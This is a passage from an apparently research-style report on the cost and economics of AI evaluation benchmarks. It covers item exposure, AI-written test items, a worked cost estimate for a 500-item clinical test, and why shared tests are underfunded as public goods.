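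### A model of how tests lose value

Esposito and Zhang describe this loss of value with a formal model. Let θ be the difficulty of an item and c the ability of leading models. Let z be the item's exposure, from 0 if developers and their models know nothing about it to 1 if it is completely predictable. The item's power to distinguish leading models is

d = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

where φ is a function that is highest when θ equals c and falls on either side. An item is therefore most informative when its difficulty is close to the ability of leading models. Exposure reduces its value at any difficulty.

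The validity of the whole test, B, is the sum of d over all the items, with more weight on the important ones. A model's score is its true quality, plus any systematic bias, plus random error divided by B, so halving B doubles the random error in the score.

Suppose a test has three equally important items, with difficulties of 2, 4 and 6. Let φ be 1 when an item's difficulty matches ability and fall by 0.25 for each point of difference, until it reaches 0. These numbers are invented.

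| Difficulty of item | Value at launch (ability 4) | Value later (ability 8) | Value later, if the hardest item is half exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total (B) | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

By the last column, B has fallen to an eighth of its original value, so the random error is eight times as large. One new, unexposed item with a difficulty of 8 would add 1 to the total, four times as much as the three old items contribute together.

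The fall in value follows from the assumed shape of φ, which is reasonable and fits Ndzomga's formula for information. Esposito and Zhang also assume that the cost of writing an item, C(θ), is convex, meaning it rises faster and faster with difficulty (C″ > 0). Their conclusion that replacement costs accelerate as models improve largely restates this assumption. An item with a difficulty of 8 would cost four times as much as one with a difficulty of 4 if cost rose with the square of difficulty, but only twice as much if cost were proportional to difficulty.

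As evidence, Esposito and Zhang cite the higher pay premium for difficult evaluation work. This supports the idea that harder items cost more, but a gap between the hardest and easiest tasks cannot show that the cost accelerates. The cost of an item also depends on how many hours it takes, not only on hourly pay.

In mathematics, very hard items can require little new writing. For FrontierMath Erdős, Bloom chose from 652 problems that were already open. This wouldn't work in medicine, because a case that no doctor can solve has no reliable answer to grade against. The cost of an item may therefore rise steeply with its difficulty in medicine, even if it doesn't in mathematics.

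In the model, items also have value only for separating leading AI systems, which is not the main purpose of a test with a pass mark. An item about penicillin allergy is still worth including when every current system gets it right, because the next one might get it wrong. A licensing exam likewise remains useful when most candidates pass. A high-stakes test of competence could therefore stay useful longer than a leaderboard, if its items stay private and medically up to date.

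### Can AI write the replacements?

AI can already draft some types of items for almost nothing. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that automatically updates MMBench, a multiple-choice test for models that interpret images. It collects recent pictures from the web, and AI models write a question about each one, along with an answer and a plan for working it out. Image-analysis tools follow the plan and describe what they find in words. Another model answers the question from those descriptions without seeing the picture, and the system keeps the item only if the two answers match.

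One update produced 5,900 items in one to two hours for about $30, or half a cent each. Liu and colleagues estimate that writing a test of that size by hand would take one to two months and cost thousands to tens of thousands of dollars.

People then checked the items for three random samples, each covering 10% of the images, and found that 96.06% of the answers were correct. At that rate, about 230 of the 5,900 answers are wrong. If the roughly 1,770 checks took a minute each at $20 an hour, they would cost $590, about 20 times the cost of generating the update.

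A 4% error rate in a test's answer key may be acceptable for comparing weak models, but it is probably too high for a medical test. The best system on NOHARM made potentially severe errors in 2.9% of cases, so errors in the answer key could outnumber the severe errors the test is supposed to find. As in the MedCalc-Bench audit, good models would lose marks for correct answers. A model that shared the item writer's mistakes would gain marks, so the errors might not affect all models equally.

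Liu and colleagues tested only six small open models, and the best scored 83%. The models ranked similarly on the old and new versions, with a correlation of 0.83, but six models are too few to be conclusive. Errors in the answer key would be a bigger problem for leading models, since even a perfect model would score only about 96%.

Independent checking could reduce the error rate considerably. Two qualified people would each answer the item without seeing the stored answer, and a third would settle any disagreement. If the first two each missed a fifth of the faulty items, and their misses were unrelated, the share of faulty items would fall from 4% to 0.16% (4% × 0.2 × 0.2). In practice, reviewers tend to miss the same subtle mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. Reviewers could also reject items that have a correct answer but test nothing a doctor needs to know.

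Two five-minute checks of each item, at $100 an hour, would cost about $98,000 for 5,900 medical items and about $8,300 for a 500-item test. Drafting the items would cost very little by comparison.

AI may save more money by finding mistakes than by writing items. Epoch AI's 2026 review of FrontierMath, which used AI, found a far higher share of errors than the second reviews at launch. *Are AI benchmarks doomed?*, by two Epoch AI staff members, argues that AI can speed up benchmark development and that saturation is less alarming than it seems. The FrontierMath review supports the claim about faster development, though people still had to confirm the errors.

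### Secret or published items

Keeping items secret slows contamination, which makes a test last longer, but it also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes. An outside reader spotted a meaningless formula in one of the first FrontierMath problems that Epoch AI published, and the problem's author confirmed the error. Outsiders could not check the private problems, many of which stayed faulty for 19 months. The MedCalc-Bench audit was possible because that benchmark's items were public.

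Truong and colleagues recommend keeping a test's content private but publishing its design, including what the test measures and the evidence that it does so. The owner of the SAT, a US university admissions test, keeps the questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology also keeps its face-recognition test images private while publishing its procedures and results.

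Esposito and Zhang's model supports a similar conclusion: publishing live items increases z, but publishing how the items are written, who reviews them and when they are retired does not. However, a public procedure cannot replace reading the items. FrontierMath's announcement described its peer review in some detail, and outsiders still could not have known how many problems were wrong.

An AI test is also harder to keep secret than an exam for students. A student remembers a few questions, but an evaluator who tests a commercial model over the internet sends every question to the developer's computers. Truong and colleagues warn that the developer may store the questions, which could then end up in training data. The evaluator could ask for a contract that forbids storage, or run the model on computers the developer cannot access, but both require the developer's cooperation.

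Secrecy can raise running costs as well. Hugging Face points out that several groups often pay to run the same model on the same test, and urges them to share full logs so others can reuse the results. Liu's audit of HAL relied on logs like these. But a secret test's logs would reveal its items, so the evaluator could share them only with a few trusted auditors.

One compromise is to retire some items each year and publish them with their answers and review records. An evaluator who retired 100 items a year from a 500-item test would need 100 replacements each year. Outsiders could then estimate the error rate in the items still in use, as long as the evaluator chose the retired ones at random.

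## A worked estimate for one professional field

A 500-item test of clinical advice would cost about $750,000 in doctors' pay to reach the expert-reviewed level, and about $1.5 million in total to reach exam grade. Adding one study of patient outcomes would bring the total to between $4.5 million and $17.5 million. These figures are calculations, not reported prices. They are in 2026 US dollars and assume American doctors do the work.

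Each item in this hypothetical test is a written patient case with a reference answer and about 12 scoring criteria. An item is much longer than a multiple-choice question but simpler than a ClinConsensus case, which has 30 criteria.

### The cost of one item

The cost per retained item is

hourly pay × (writing hours + reviewers × review hours) ÷ survival rate

Suppose doctors earn $150 an hour, a draft takes four hours to write, two reviewers spend an hour each on it, and 60% of drafts are kept. Each draft then takes six hours. Dividing by 0.6 to account for rejected drafts gives ten hours, or $1,500, per kept item. A 500-item test therefore needs about 833 drafts and costs $750,000.

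Pay is the best-supported of these inputs. Becker's ASC reports an average wage of $262,040 a year for US physicians, based on official data for May 2025. That is about $126 an hour for a 2,080-hour year, or $145 to $157 with the 15% to 25% premium that Esposito and Zhang found for AI work. Mercor, which recruits professionals for AI developers, has offered similar pay in its *Medical Expert* listing: $130 to $150 an hour for doctors with at least two years of US practice, plus a $30 bonus for top performers.

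An evaluator who hires through such a company pays more than the doctor receives. Sacra, which publishes research for investors, estimates that contractors receive 60% to 70% of Mercor's gross revenue. At 65%, an hour that earns the doctor $150 costs the evaluator about $231. This section's estimate assumes direct hiring, which avoids the markup but takes staff time. For *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), a study of medical fact-checking, researchers spent four weeks choosing five experts from 117 proposals on the freelance site Upwork.

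Published figures for physicians' hours vary widely. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, planned only an hour per case: 30 minutes to create it and 15 minutes for each of two reviewers. The physicians earned about 11,000 yen per case, or roughly $70 at 150 yen to the dollar. But adapting an existing conversation should take less time than writing a new one.

*ClinConsensus* reports 8 to 16 hours of writing per case, depending on difficulty, plus two to four hours of review. Across its mix of easy and hard cases, writing and review together average about 15 hours per case, or half an hour per criterion. At that pace, a case with 12 criteria would take six hours, which matches the assumption in the calculation.

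But those reported hours may be too high. At that rate, the benchmark's 2,500 cases would have taken about 37,000 hours, and the benchmark cost roughly 1.6 million yuan to build. That implies pay of only 43 yuan (about $6) an hour for a workforce of mostly attending physicians at large hospitals. PLawBench's lawyers took 12 minutes per criterion, and at that pace a 12-criterion case would take 2.4 hours.

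The 60% survival rate falls between the rates in two medical examples. NOHARM kept 67% of its candidate cases. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), which tests how models weigh competing values in clinical decisions, kept 45% (50 of the 110 model-written cases its physicians reviewed).

The formula includes the cost of two reviews for every draft, though a second reviewer need not read a draft that the first has rejected. Skipping those second reviews would save the evaluator $50,000 if the first reviewers caught all 333 bad drafts. Letting authors revise weak drafts would raise the survival rate but add hours. The largest team on ClinConsensus allowed up to three rounds of revision before dropping a case.

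### From expert-reviewed to exam-grade

The $750,000 pays only for doctors' work on the items. An exam-grade test also needs a human baseline, which would cost $112,500 if three experts each spent half an hour on every item. Three staff for a year, at $200,000 each, would add $600,000 and bring the total to about $1.46 million.

The staff budget is reasonable for a US employer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) gives average wages of $126,800 for data scientists and $115,700 for statisticians. Two data scientists and a statistician would together earn about $369,000, leaving $231,000 for benefits, payroll taxes, office costs and computing.

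The $1.46 million still does not cover the content plan and pass mark that an exam-grade test requires, or a check of the AI grader. Together, these three items add only $65,500.

| Component | Calculation | Basis | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and review | 500 items × $1,500 | Formula above | $750,000 |
| Human baseline | 500 items × 3 experts × 30 minutes | Assumed time | $112,500 |
| Content plan | 100 doctors × 2 hours of diary-keeping | Diary method used for medical exams, assumed numbers | $30,000 |
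| Pass mark | 10 judges × 500 items × 2 minutes | Angoff method, assumed time | $25,000 |
| Grader check | 3 doctors × 1,400 labels × 1 minute | About as many labels as NOHARM, assumed time | $10,500 |
| Staff | 3 people × $200,000 | US wages plus employment costs | $600,000 |
| Total | | | $1,528,000 |

Half an hour an item may be too short for the baseline. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports that OpenAI paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert-level questions, which took about two hours each. At two hours, the baseline would cost $450,000.

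Testing the experts on a sample of items would save money. ClinConsensus tested physicians on 285 of its 2,500 cases, and their answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria, or 34%. The models met 40% to 52%, which would look like failure without the physicians' results for comparison. The comparison is rough because physicians graded the physicians' answers, while an AI model graded the other models' answers.

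ClinConsensus also uses the physicians' average to set a threshold of ten criteria, and an answer that meets fewer earns no credit. This method is cheap, but it cannot replace a pass mark, because the average reflects what doctors typically wrote. An answer might reach the threshold and still miss the criterion that keeps a patient safe.

Replacing a third of the items each year would cost $250,000. A baseline for the new items would add $37,500, and keeping one of the three staff would add $200,000, for a total of $487,500 a year. Upkeep would exceed the cost of building the test after a little more than three years.

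Running the test would cost less than replacing its items. Bedi and colleagues estimated that testing one model on all 35 parts of MedHELM cost $805 to $1,806. Grading accounted for much of this. The cheapest model cost $39 to run and $766 to grade. Agent tasks would cost more. At HAL's average of $1.84 per attempt, giving one agent 500 tasks eight times each would cost $7,360. Testing 20 agents a year would cost about $147,000.

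### The cost of linking scores to patient outcomes

The cost of the outcome study is the least certain part of the estimate. Grants and trial sizes give a rough price for one study, but validating a test might take more than one.

A trial in Kenya gives a good idea of the work involved. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, 2026) randomised 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI tool. Clinical officers provide much of the country's primary care. The tool used OpenAI's GPT-4o to read their notes and warn them of possible mistakes. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in 12 weeks. Research assistants phoned the patients after 3 and 14 days, and a panel of six family physicians judged whether treatment had failed.

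Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The trial therefore could not establish whether the tool prevented treatment failures.

The tool did improve the officers' written work. In a review of 2,000 consultations, the odds that experts would rate the treatment plan as appropriate were 71% higher with AI. A benchmark that scores written plans would probably have shown this improvement, but the effect on patients remained unclear.

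Agweyu and colleagues planned to enroll enough patients to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. The standard formula for comparing two groups gives about 10,800 patients per group to detect a fall from 2% to 1.5%. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so the Kenyan team increased its sample by half. With the same adjustment, the trial would need about 32,000 patients in total. Hospital admissions and deaths affected fewer than 0.5% of patients, and detecting a modest difference in them could need more than 100,000.

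Grant limits give an idea of the price. Evidence for AI in Health (EVAH), an initiative of Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation, funds studies of AI tools used by frontline health workers in Africa and Asia. Its *Request for Proposals* (2026) offers up to $1 million for an early study of how a tool performs in practice and up to $3 million for an evaluation of its impact. The larger grant is the better guide because the smaller one is mainly for questions such as usability and fit with clinic routines.

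PRISM, a US trial of whether AI helps radiologists read mammograms, is at the upper end. UCLA Health's *UCLA to lead $16 million national study on artificial intelligence* reports that the Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute is paying for it. According to BiotechHunter's *A Trial Comparing Screening Mammography With and Without Assistance From Artificial Intelligence*, PRISM will enrol 400,000 people, so the $16 million works out to $40 per person.

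A trial the size of Kenya's that used a full $3 million grant would cost about $310 per patient. At $40 to $310 per patient, a 32,000-patient trial would cost $1.3 million to $10 million, and a 100,000-patient trial would cost $4 million to $31 million. One study could therefore plausibly cost $3 million to $16 million, though neither end is a firm limit. Adding the exam-grade test brings the total to $4.5 million to $17.5 million.

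Validating the test the way SABRE validated bone density would take many such trials, and even ten would cost $30 million to $160 million.

One large trial of several tools might be cheaper. EDITH, a British trial of AI in breast screening, will include 660,000 women at about 30 centres, according to ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer*. Each centre will use one approved AI tool, chosen at random. Researchers could compare the tools' benchmark scores with their results in the clinic, but with so few tools they could only roughly estimate how the two are related.

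Reviewing records costs much less than a trial. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, physicians checked 1,469 consultations from Kenyan clinics that used an AI tool. They found actively harmful advice in 115 of them (7.8%), and in 67 cases it reached the final notes. If two physicians spent 15 minutes each on every record at $150 an hour, the review would cost about $110,000. The review would show how often clinicians accept bad advice, but its harm ratings would still be physicians' judgements.

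Small randomised studies are cheaper still, but many don't involve patients. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students worked on written cases. Those with a language model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for the rest. The study did not test whether patients would recover sooner.

Time is also a problem. PRISM started in October 2025 and is due to finish collecting data on its main outcome in March 2028. The Kenyan results appeared 14 months after the first patient enrolled, and Agweyu and colleagues warn that newer models would probably perform differently.

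### Which inputs matter most

The table changes one input at a time and leaves the rest at their starting values. The one-hour and 15-hour cases use the times from JHealthBench-L and ClinConsensus. The low pay figure is the most the medical fact-checkers earned, and the high one includes a recruitment company's share.

| Input | Changed to | Cost per item | Cost of 500 items | Exam-grade total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
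| None | Starting values | $1,500 | $750,000 | $1.53 million |
| Hours per draft, including review (6) | 1 | $250 | $125,000 | $0.90 million |
| | 15 | $3,750 | $1.88 million | $2.65 million |
| Hourly pay ($150) | $35 | $350 | $175,000 | $0.82 million |
| | $231 | $2,310 | $1.16 million | $2.03 million |
| Survival rate (60%) | 90% | $1,000 | $500,000 | $1.28 million |
| | 30% | $3,000 | $1.5 million | $2.28 million |
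| Reviewers (2) | 1 | $1,250 | $625,000 | $1.40 million |
| | 3 | $1,750 | $875,000 | $1.65 million |
| Staff budget ($600,000) | $300,000 | $1,500 | $750,000 | $1.23 million |
| | $1.2 million | $1,500 | $750,000 | $2.13 million |

Hours per draft affect the estimate most, followed by pay. Halving the survival rate to 30% doubles the item cost. A third reviewer adds $125,000, which is cheap if it prevents an error rate like MedCalc-Bench's.

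Using AI to write the drafts could cut the cost considerably, even if physicians rejected more of them. If each draft took no writing hours and two one-hour reviews, and 45% of drafts survived, an item would cost about $660 and the full set about $330,000. Physicians edited 24 of the 50 cases that survived in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, so reviewers may need more time. An extra hour per draft would raise the cost of the set to $495,000, still a third less than the starting estimate.

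Evaluators can also reuse answers that specialists have already written. *PhysicianBench* (2026) built its tasks from electronic consultations, and its 11 clinicians only had to check that each task was faithful to the specialist's answer, clinically coherent and safe. If reuse cut the writing time for each item from four hours to one, 500 items would cost $375,000.

Neither method reduces the other costs of an exam-grade test. The staff, baseline, content plan, pass mark and grader check would cost $778,000 even if the items were free. An outcome study, if included, accounts for 66% to 91% of the total, so errors in the item cost then matter much less.

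### Comparison with exams, benchmarks and endpoints

The item cost of $1,500 is close to the middle estimate for FrontierMath, about $1,340 per problem. It also matches the bottom of Rudner's range for exam items, $1,500 to $2,500, but that range dates from about 2007. US consumer prices have since risen by more than half, so the same items would now cost at least $2,250 to $3,750. The exam-grade total of about $3,060 per item is within the updated range. This match is partly a coincidence, since exam items are shorter than clinical cases but are tried out on real candidates.

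The Chinese benchmarks were much cheaper. PLawBench's three hours per question would cost $450 at $150 an hour, less than a third of the estimate. The estimate is higher because it includes twice as much time per draft and the cost of rejected drafts. ClinConsensus cost about 640 yuan ($91) per case. Its reported hours would cost about $2,200 per case at American pay, so the difference comes from lower pay.

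SABRE's $2 million is slightly more than the exam-grade total and far below the cost of the test with an outcome study, mainly because SABRE could reuse existing trial data.

AI trials can be cheap per patient. PRISM costs $40 per patient, about a thousandth of the $41,000 median for pivotal drug trials. Its participants are having mammograms anyway, and the trial changes only how radiologists read them. In Kenya, the language model cost four cents per patient. But these trials need so many patients that their total cost can approach the $19 million median for a pivotal drug trial.

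### Twenty fields

Multiplying by 20 gives a rough price for tests in fields such as law, engineering and accounting.

| | One field | Twenty fields |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-reviewed items, excluding staff | $750,000 | $15 million |
| Exam-grade test | $1.53 million | $31 million |
| Exam-grade test with one outcome study | $4.5–17.5 million | $91–351 million |
| Upkeep per year, without new outcome studies | $487,500 | $9.8 million |

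Doctors' time is expensive, so the exam-grade total is probably somewhat high. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor's experts earn an average of $86 an hour. At that rate, an exam-grade test would cost about $1.13 million, or $23 million for 20 fields. The outcome figures are much less reliable outside medicine. A hospital routinely records deaths and readmissions, but a law firm may never learn whether different advice would have served a client better.

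Mercor says it pays its experts about $2 million a day, according to Fortune. These payments cover work on training models as well as testing them. Exam-grade tests in all 20 fields would cost about as much as 15 days of these payments, and a year's upkeep about as much as five. Adding an outcome study in every field would raise the total to between 45 and 175 days.

EVAH has a joint budget of $60 million, according to Wellcome. That would pay for exam-grade tests in all 20 fields and leave about $29 million. The full $60 million would instead pay for 20 outcome studies at EVAH's $3 million maximum, but only three the size of PRISM.

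## Whether underinvestment is a public-goods failure

Exam-grade tests in 20 professional fields would cost about $31 million. That is a small sum for the AI industry, yet no benchmark with a known or estimated cost has cost that much. Economists can explain this as a public-goods problem, in which everyone benefits from a good test but nobody wants to pay for it. This helps explain why shared tests tend to provide only a cheap level of evidence. It doesn't establish how much more anyone should spend, and several obstacles to better tests would remain even without free-riding.

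### Public goods and knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* quotes Paul Samuelson's 1954 definition of a "collective consumption good", in which one person's use takes nothing away from anyone else's. In 1959 Richard Musgrave proposed a different criterion, that suppliers cannot exclude people who don't pay. Economists now usually require both conditions for a public good, and national defence is the standard example. A film in a cinema is a club good, because many people can watch it at once but the cinema can turn away anyone without a ticket. Fish in the sea are a common-pool resource, because anyone can catch them and every catch leaves fewer for others.

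Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, applied similar reasoning to knowledge. Firms spend too little on research because it is risky and because they capture only part of what their findings are worth. Knowledge also costs the same to produce however many people use it. If tests show that a metal resists high heat, manufacturers who use the metal benefit, and so does an inventor prompted to examine related metals. No workable patent system could make all of them pay. AI tests produce this kind of knowledge. If one reveals that models often miss drug interactions, rival developers can look for the same fault in their own models without buying anything.

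Applied to AI evaluation, the argument has four steps:

1. One party's use of an evaluation leaves it intact for everyone else.
2. The producer cannot keep non-payers out.
3. The producer therefore captures only part of the evaluation's value.
4. Producers therefore build too few evaluations, or build them too cheaply.

The first two steps hold for some parts of an evaluation but not others. Tassey (2008) similarly argues that some elements of industrial technology are closer to public goods than others.

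| Part of the evaluation | Does use leave less for others? | Can the producer keep non-payers out? | Type of good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published scores | No | No | Public good |
| Published items | Yes, if developers train on them | No | Common-pool resource |
| Secret items, used for paying clients | Slowly, as information leaks | Yes | Club good |
| Staff time spent testing a model | Yes | Yes | Private good |

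### How use wears out a test

Any number of hospitals can read a published score without reducing its value to others. But test items lose value with exposure, and even an evaluator who uses new ones gradually reveals which kinds of task the test covers.

*Strategic Evaluation*, by Truong, Wang and colleagues, models this leak mathematically. An evaluator draws k tasks in each round, and the developer sees them afterwards. After t rounds, the developer has seen m = k × t tasks and starts to specialise in what the evaluator tends to ask, at the expense of other things users need. If there are N possible tasks, the upper limit on the resulting loss is proportional to m ÷ (m + N).

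If a field has 1,000 possible tasks and the evaluator reveals 50 a month, the limit reaches 37.5% of its maximum after a year (600 ÷ 1,600). Revealing only ten a month would keep the limit to about 11% (120 ÷ 1,120) and the test useful for longer, but each month's score would have about 2.2 times as much random error.

This wear weakens the first step of the argument, but the market still fails. A developer that trains on public items gets a higher score, while everyone who relied on the test loses a useful measure. The problem is closer to overuse of a shared resource, as in overfishing, than to undersupply of a public good such as lighthouses. Money for a new test would be partly wasted unless someone also controlled access and paid for replacements, which make up about half of a medical test's estimated upkeep.

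### Keeping non-payers out

An evaluator that keeps its test items secret can charge each developer for a test and exclude those that don't pay, much as exam bodies do with candidates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that excludability depends on technology and law. Radio stations, for example, had no practical way to shut out listeners until digital technology gave them one.

Secrecy also has a benefit unrelated to revenue. Truong and colleagues prove that a fixed, published set of tasks cannot reward a developer for doing well on anything outside it. A developer that can't predict the tasks does best by preparing for everything it thinks might come up.

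But scores are harder to restrict than test items. Once a developer quotes its result at a product launch, hospitals, regulators and rivals learn from it for free. An evaluator could forbid publication and sell the results to subscribers, but as Arrow observes, any buyer of information can reproduce it at little or no cost. Buyers also can't judge what the information is worth until they have seen it, by which point they have no need to pay.

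When a test is a club good, charging for access to its results can cover its cost but still exclude many people who could use them. Suppose a clinic would gain $5,000 from seeing a set of results, and the evaluator charges $10,000. The clinic goes without and the $5,000 benefit is lost, although sharing the results would have cost almost nothing.

Selling something private alongside the public good can reduce this waste. Shipowners funded British lighthouses through dues they paid at the ports, though the light served every passing ship. An evaluator could similarly sell developers confidential reports on their models' mistakes and publish the overall scores for free.

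### The share of value a producer captures

Esposito and Zhang formalise the third and fourth steps as Proposition 4. Let V be the value of a test to society, which rises with spending on its validity, and let C be the cost. The best level of spending for society maximises V − C. A private producer receives only a share α of the value, so it maximises αV − C. When α is below 1, the producer spends too little, because it stops when its share of the extra value no longer covers the extra cost.

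The size of the shortfall depends on α. Suppose spending I million dollars creates 4√I million dollars of value. This formula is invented, but it follows Esposito and Zhang in assuming that each extra dollar adds less value than the one before.

| Share captured (α) | Private spending | Value to society, minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.00 million | $4.00 million |
| 90% | $3.24 million | $3.96 million |
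| 50% | $1.00 million | $3.00 million |
| 10% | $0.04 million | $0.76 million |

A producer who captures 90% of the value spends 19% too little, and society loses 1% of the possible net benefit. If the producer captures 10%, society loses 81%. Proposition 4 assumes incomplete capture without measuring it, so it doesn't show whether the shortfall is trivial or severe. Esposito and Zhang list the value of α, and whether it differs between fields, as open questions. α probably differs a great deal. A developer that uses a test to improve its own product may capture much of the value, while a university group that gives its benchmark away gets little besides citations.

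The proposition also leaves out other motives. Researchers build benchmarks out of curiosity or concern, and laboratory experiments suggest that people contribute more to public goods than purely self-interested people would. In a typical experiment, each player receives money and can put any of it into a common pot, which the experimenter doubles and divides equally. Everyone gains if all contribute, but each player gains more by keeping the money. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, total contributions usually come to 40% to 60% of the amount that would be best for the group.

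In laboratory public-goods games, contributions decline when the same people play repeatedly. Students in a laboratory are a weak guide to research groups and companies, but the decline is worrying for tests that need upkeep every year, because goodwill may be enough to launch a benchmark without sustaining the work of correcting it.

### When one firm pays for everyone

A public good does not always need public money. Suppose a test costs $2 million and five firms each value it at $0.6 million. Together they value it at $3 million, so it is worth building. But no firm builds it, because a firm that paid alone would lose $1.4 million.

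If all five firms split the bill, each pays $0.4 million for a net gain of $0.2 million. But each firm would rather let the others pay. Four firms would still benefit from funding the test at $0.5 million each, and the fifth would get the full $0.6 million of value for free. If two firms held out, the other three would have to pay about $0.67 million each, which is more than the test is worth to them, so it would not be funded. A contract that takes effect only if all five sign would help, because a firm that refused would get no test. But the contract would fail if a firm expected the other four to fund the test anyway.

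Now suppose one of the five firms values the test at $2.5 million. That firm builds it alone and gains $0.5 million, while the other four use it for free. The political economist Mancur Olson called a group with such a member "privileged". Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues apply the idea to powerful states in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, suggesting that these states might pay for AI safety out of self-interest. A large AI developer or hospital chain could likewise find it worthwhile to pay for a test alone.

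The firm in the example captures only 51% of the test's total value ($2.5 million of $4.9 million), yet the test gets built. The fourth step of the argument therefore requires more than that a firm captures only part of the value. For an all-or-nothing project, the largest beneficiary's own gain must also be less than the cost.

Better evidence is less likely to be worth its cost to a single sponsor. A firm would not add a $3 million outcome study unless the study was worth that much to the firm alone, even if patients and other hospitals would gain ten times as much. Private sponsors can therefore supply plenty of expert-reviewed benchmarks but too few outcome-validated tests, which is roughly the present situation.

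### Other explanations for the shortage

Free-riding is one of several possible causes, and each calls for a different remedy.

| Explanation | Expected evidence | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Tests are public goods | Many users, few funders, duplicated private work | Shared funding |
| Buyers cannot judge tests | Weak tests do as well as strong ones, even with restricted access | Audits and published error rates |
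| No law or liability creates demand | Spending rises sharply once a rule requires evidence | Legal requirements or liability |
| Experts are scarce | Extra money raises pay more than output | Training more item writers |
| Nobody knows how to validate the test | Rich developers' internal tests also lack outcome evidence | Research on methods |
| Firms prefer flattering tests | Plenty of tests, tilted towards sponsors' strengths | Independent control of the content |

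There is good evidence that buyers struggle to judge quality. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, describe benchmark scores as a stand-in for abilities that customers can't assess directly. Customers also struggle to assess the benchmarks themselves. Researchers widely adopted MedCalc-Bench despite its many faulty labels. Charging for access would have ended the free-riding, but it would not have corrected the labels. An audit costs far less than a new test, so buyers' difficulty in judging quality may be the cheapest of the six problems to reduce.

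Legal requirements create demand. Drug companies pay for pivotal trials to get their drugs approved, and would-be lawyers pay for exams because they can't practise otherwise. Dave and colleagues note that the EU AI Act already obliges developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to evaluate them under standardised protocols. But a law can force each developer to produce evidence about its own model without getting anyone to pay for a better shared test. Under drug regulation, companies spent billions testing their own products, while the effort to validate bone density as an endpoint that any of them could use raised $2 million in 12 years.

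The case for expert scarcity depends on the type of test. Esposito and Zhang argue that writing very hard test items well requires professional expertise, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests, and that few people have all three. In their data, harder tasks still paid a large premium after adjusting for completion time. In medicine, the premiums were concentrated in cases with unusual symptoms or several kinds of evidence to combine.

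Even so, the total labour is modest. The 500-item medical test needs about 5,000 hours of doctors' time for writing and review, or two and a half working years. Twenty such tests would need about 50 working years, spread over many professions. A shortage of experts could hold back a test meant to separate the very best models, but it does not explain well why there is no test of ordinary competence.

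Firms' preference for flattering tests is a separate problem, because it leads to the wrong tests even when spending is high. In Esposito and Zhang's Proposition 5, a firm can put effort into shifting a benchmark's weights towards items it does well on, and its incentive to do so grows with the stakes. Suppose a model scores 90 on recalling medical facts and 60 on noticing that a patient has left something out. With equal weights, it gets 75. If facts count for 80% of the total, it gets 84 without improving. A firm can achieve the same effect without openly changing the weights by leaving out questions the model does badly on.

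Keeping benchmark items private may not fix this tilt. Dave and colleagues simulated a market with six developers, 51 groups of customers and 13 benchmarks, in which developers learn from their scores what each benchmark rewards. Switching from public to private items narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on most benchmarks but widened it on a few. The researchers designed the simulation so that the benchmarks rewarded different abilities from those customers valued, and they present the results as hypotheses to investigate.

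The remaining explanation is that nobody knows how to validate these tests well. If free-riding were the only problem, developers would have excellent tests wherever they kept the benefits. Anthropic had the money and the motive to test whether Claude Opus 4.6 needed stricter safeguards, yet it fell back on a survey of its own researchers. In medicine, even the large trial in Kenya was inconclusive about patient outcomes.

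But lack of knowledge and free-riding can reinforce each other. Other people build on research into how to validate tests, and Arrow expected firms to neglect this type of basic research most. A developer that worked out how to link scores to patient harm would give every rival the method.

### Where private money goes

Developers do pay for tests whose benefits they can keep. Truong and colleagues note that developers often have private benchmarks that outside evaluators never see, and that OpenAI has invested in the FrontierMath and FrontierScience benchmarks. Companies that use AI also pay people to review its output, probe it for weaknesses, and monitor it after launch. Esposito and Zhang see this spending as a costly substitute for the missing public good, because each organisation solves the same problem alone and produces nothing that others can use. They call the total cost enormous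 but do not estimate it.

If five hospital groups each built their own exam-grade test, they would spend $7.6 million in total, while one shared test would cost $1.5 million. Some of the extra $6.1 million would be useful, because a developer would find it harder to train for five secret tests than for one, and disagreements between the tests could expose mistakes in an answer key. But if the groups pooled the money, they could pay for one test and a study of patient outcomes, which would probably teach them more.

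Training attracts money for similar reasons. A training environment is a set of tasks that a model practises on, with a way of scoring them. Building one takes much the same expert work as building a test, but the developer keeps the better model that results. Arrow's reasoning suggests that experts' time will go to training before shared tests.

There may be enough testing already, but too few tests that outsiders can see and trust. Mercor's payments to its experts are consistent with this but can't confirm it. The reported $2 million a day comes to about $730 million a year for training and testing combined. If only 5% of that went to testing, it would be $36.5 million a year, more than the cost of exam-grade tests in 20 fields.

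### Returns on public measurement programmes

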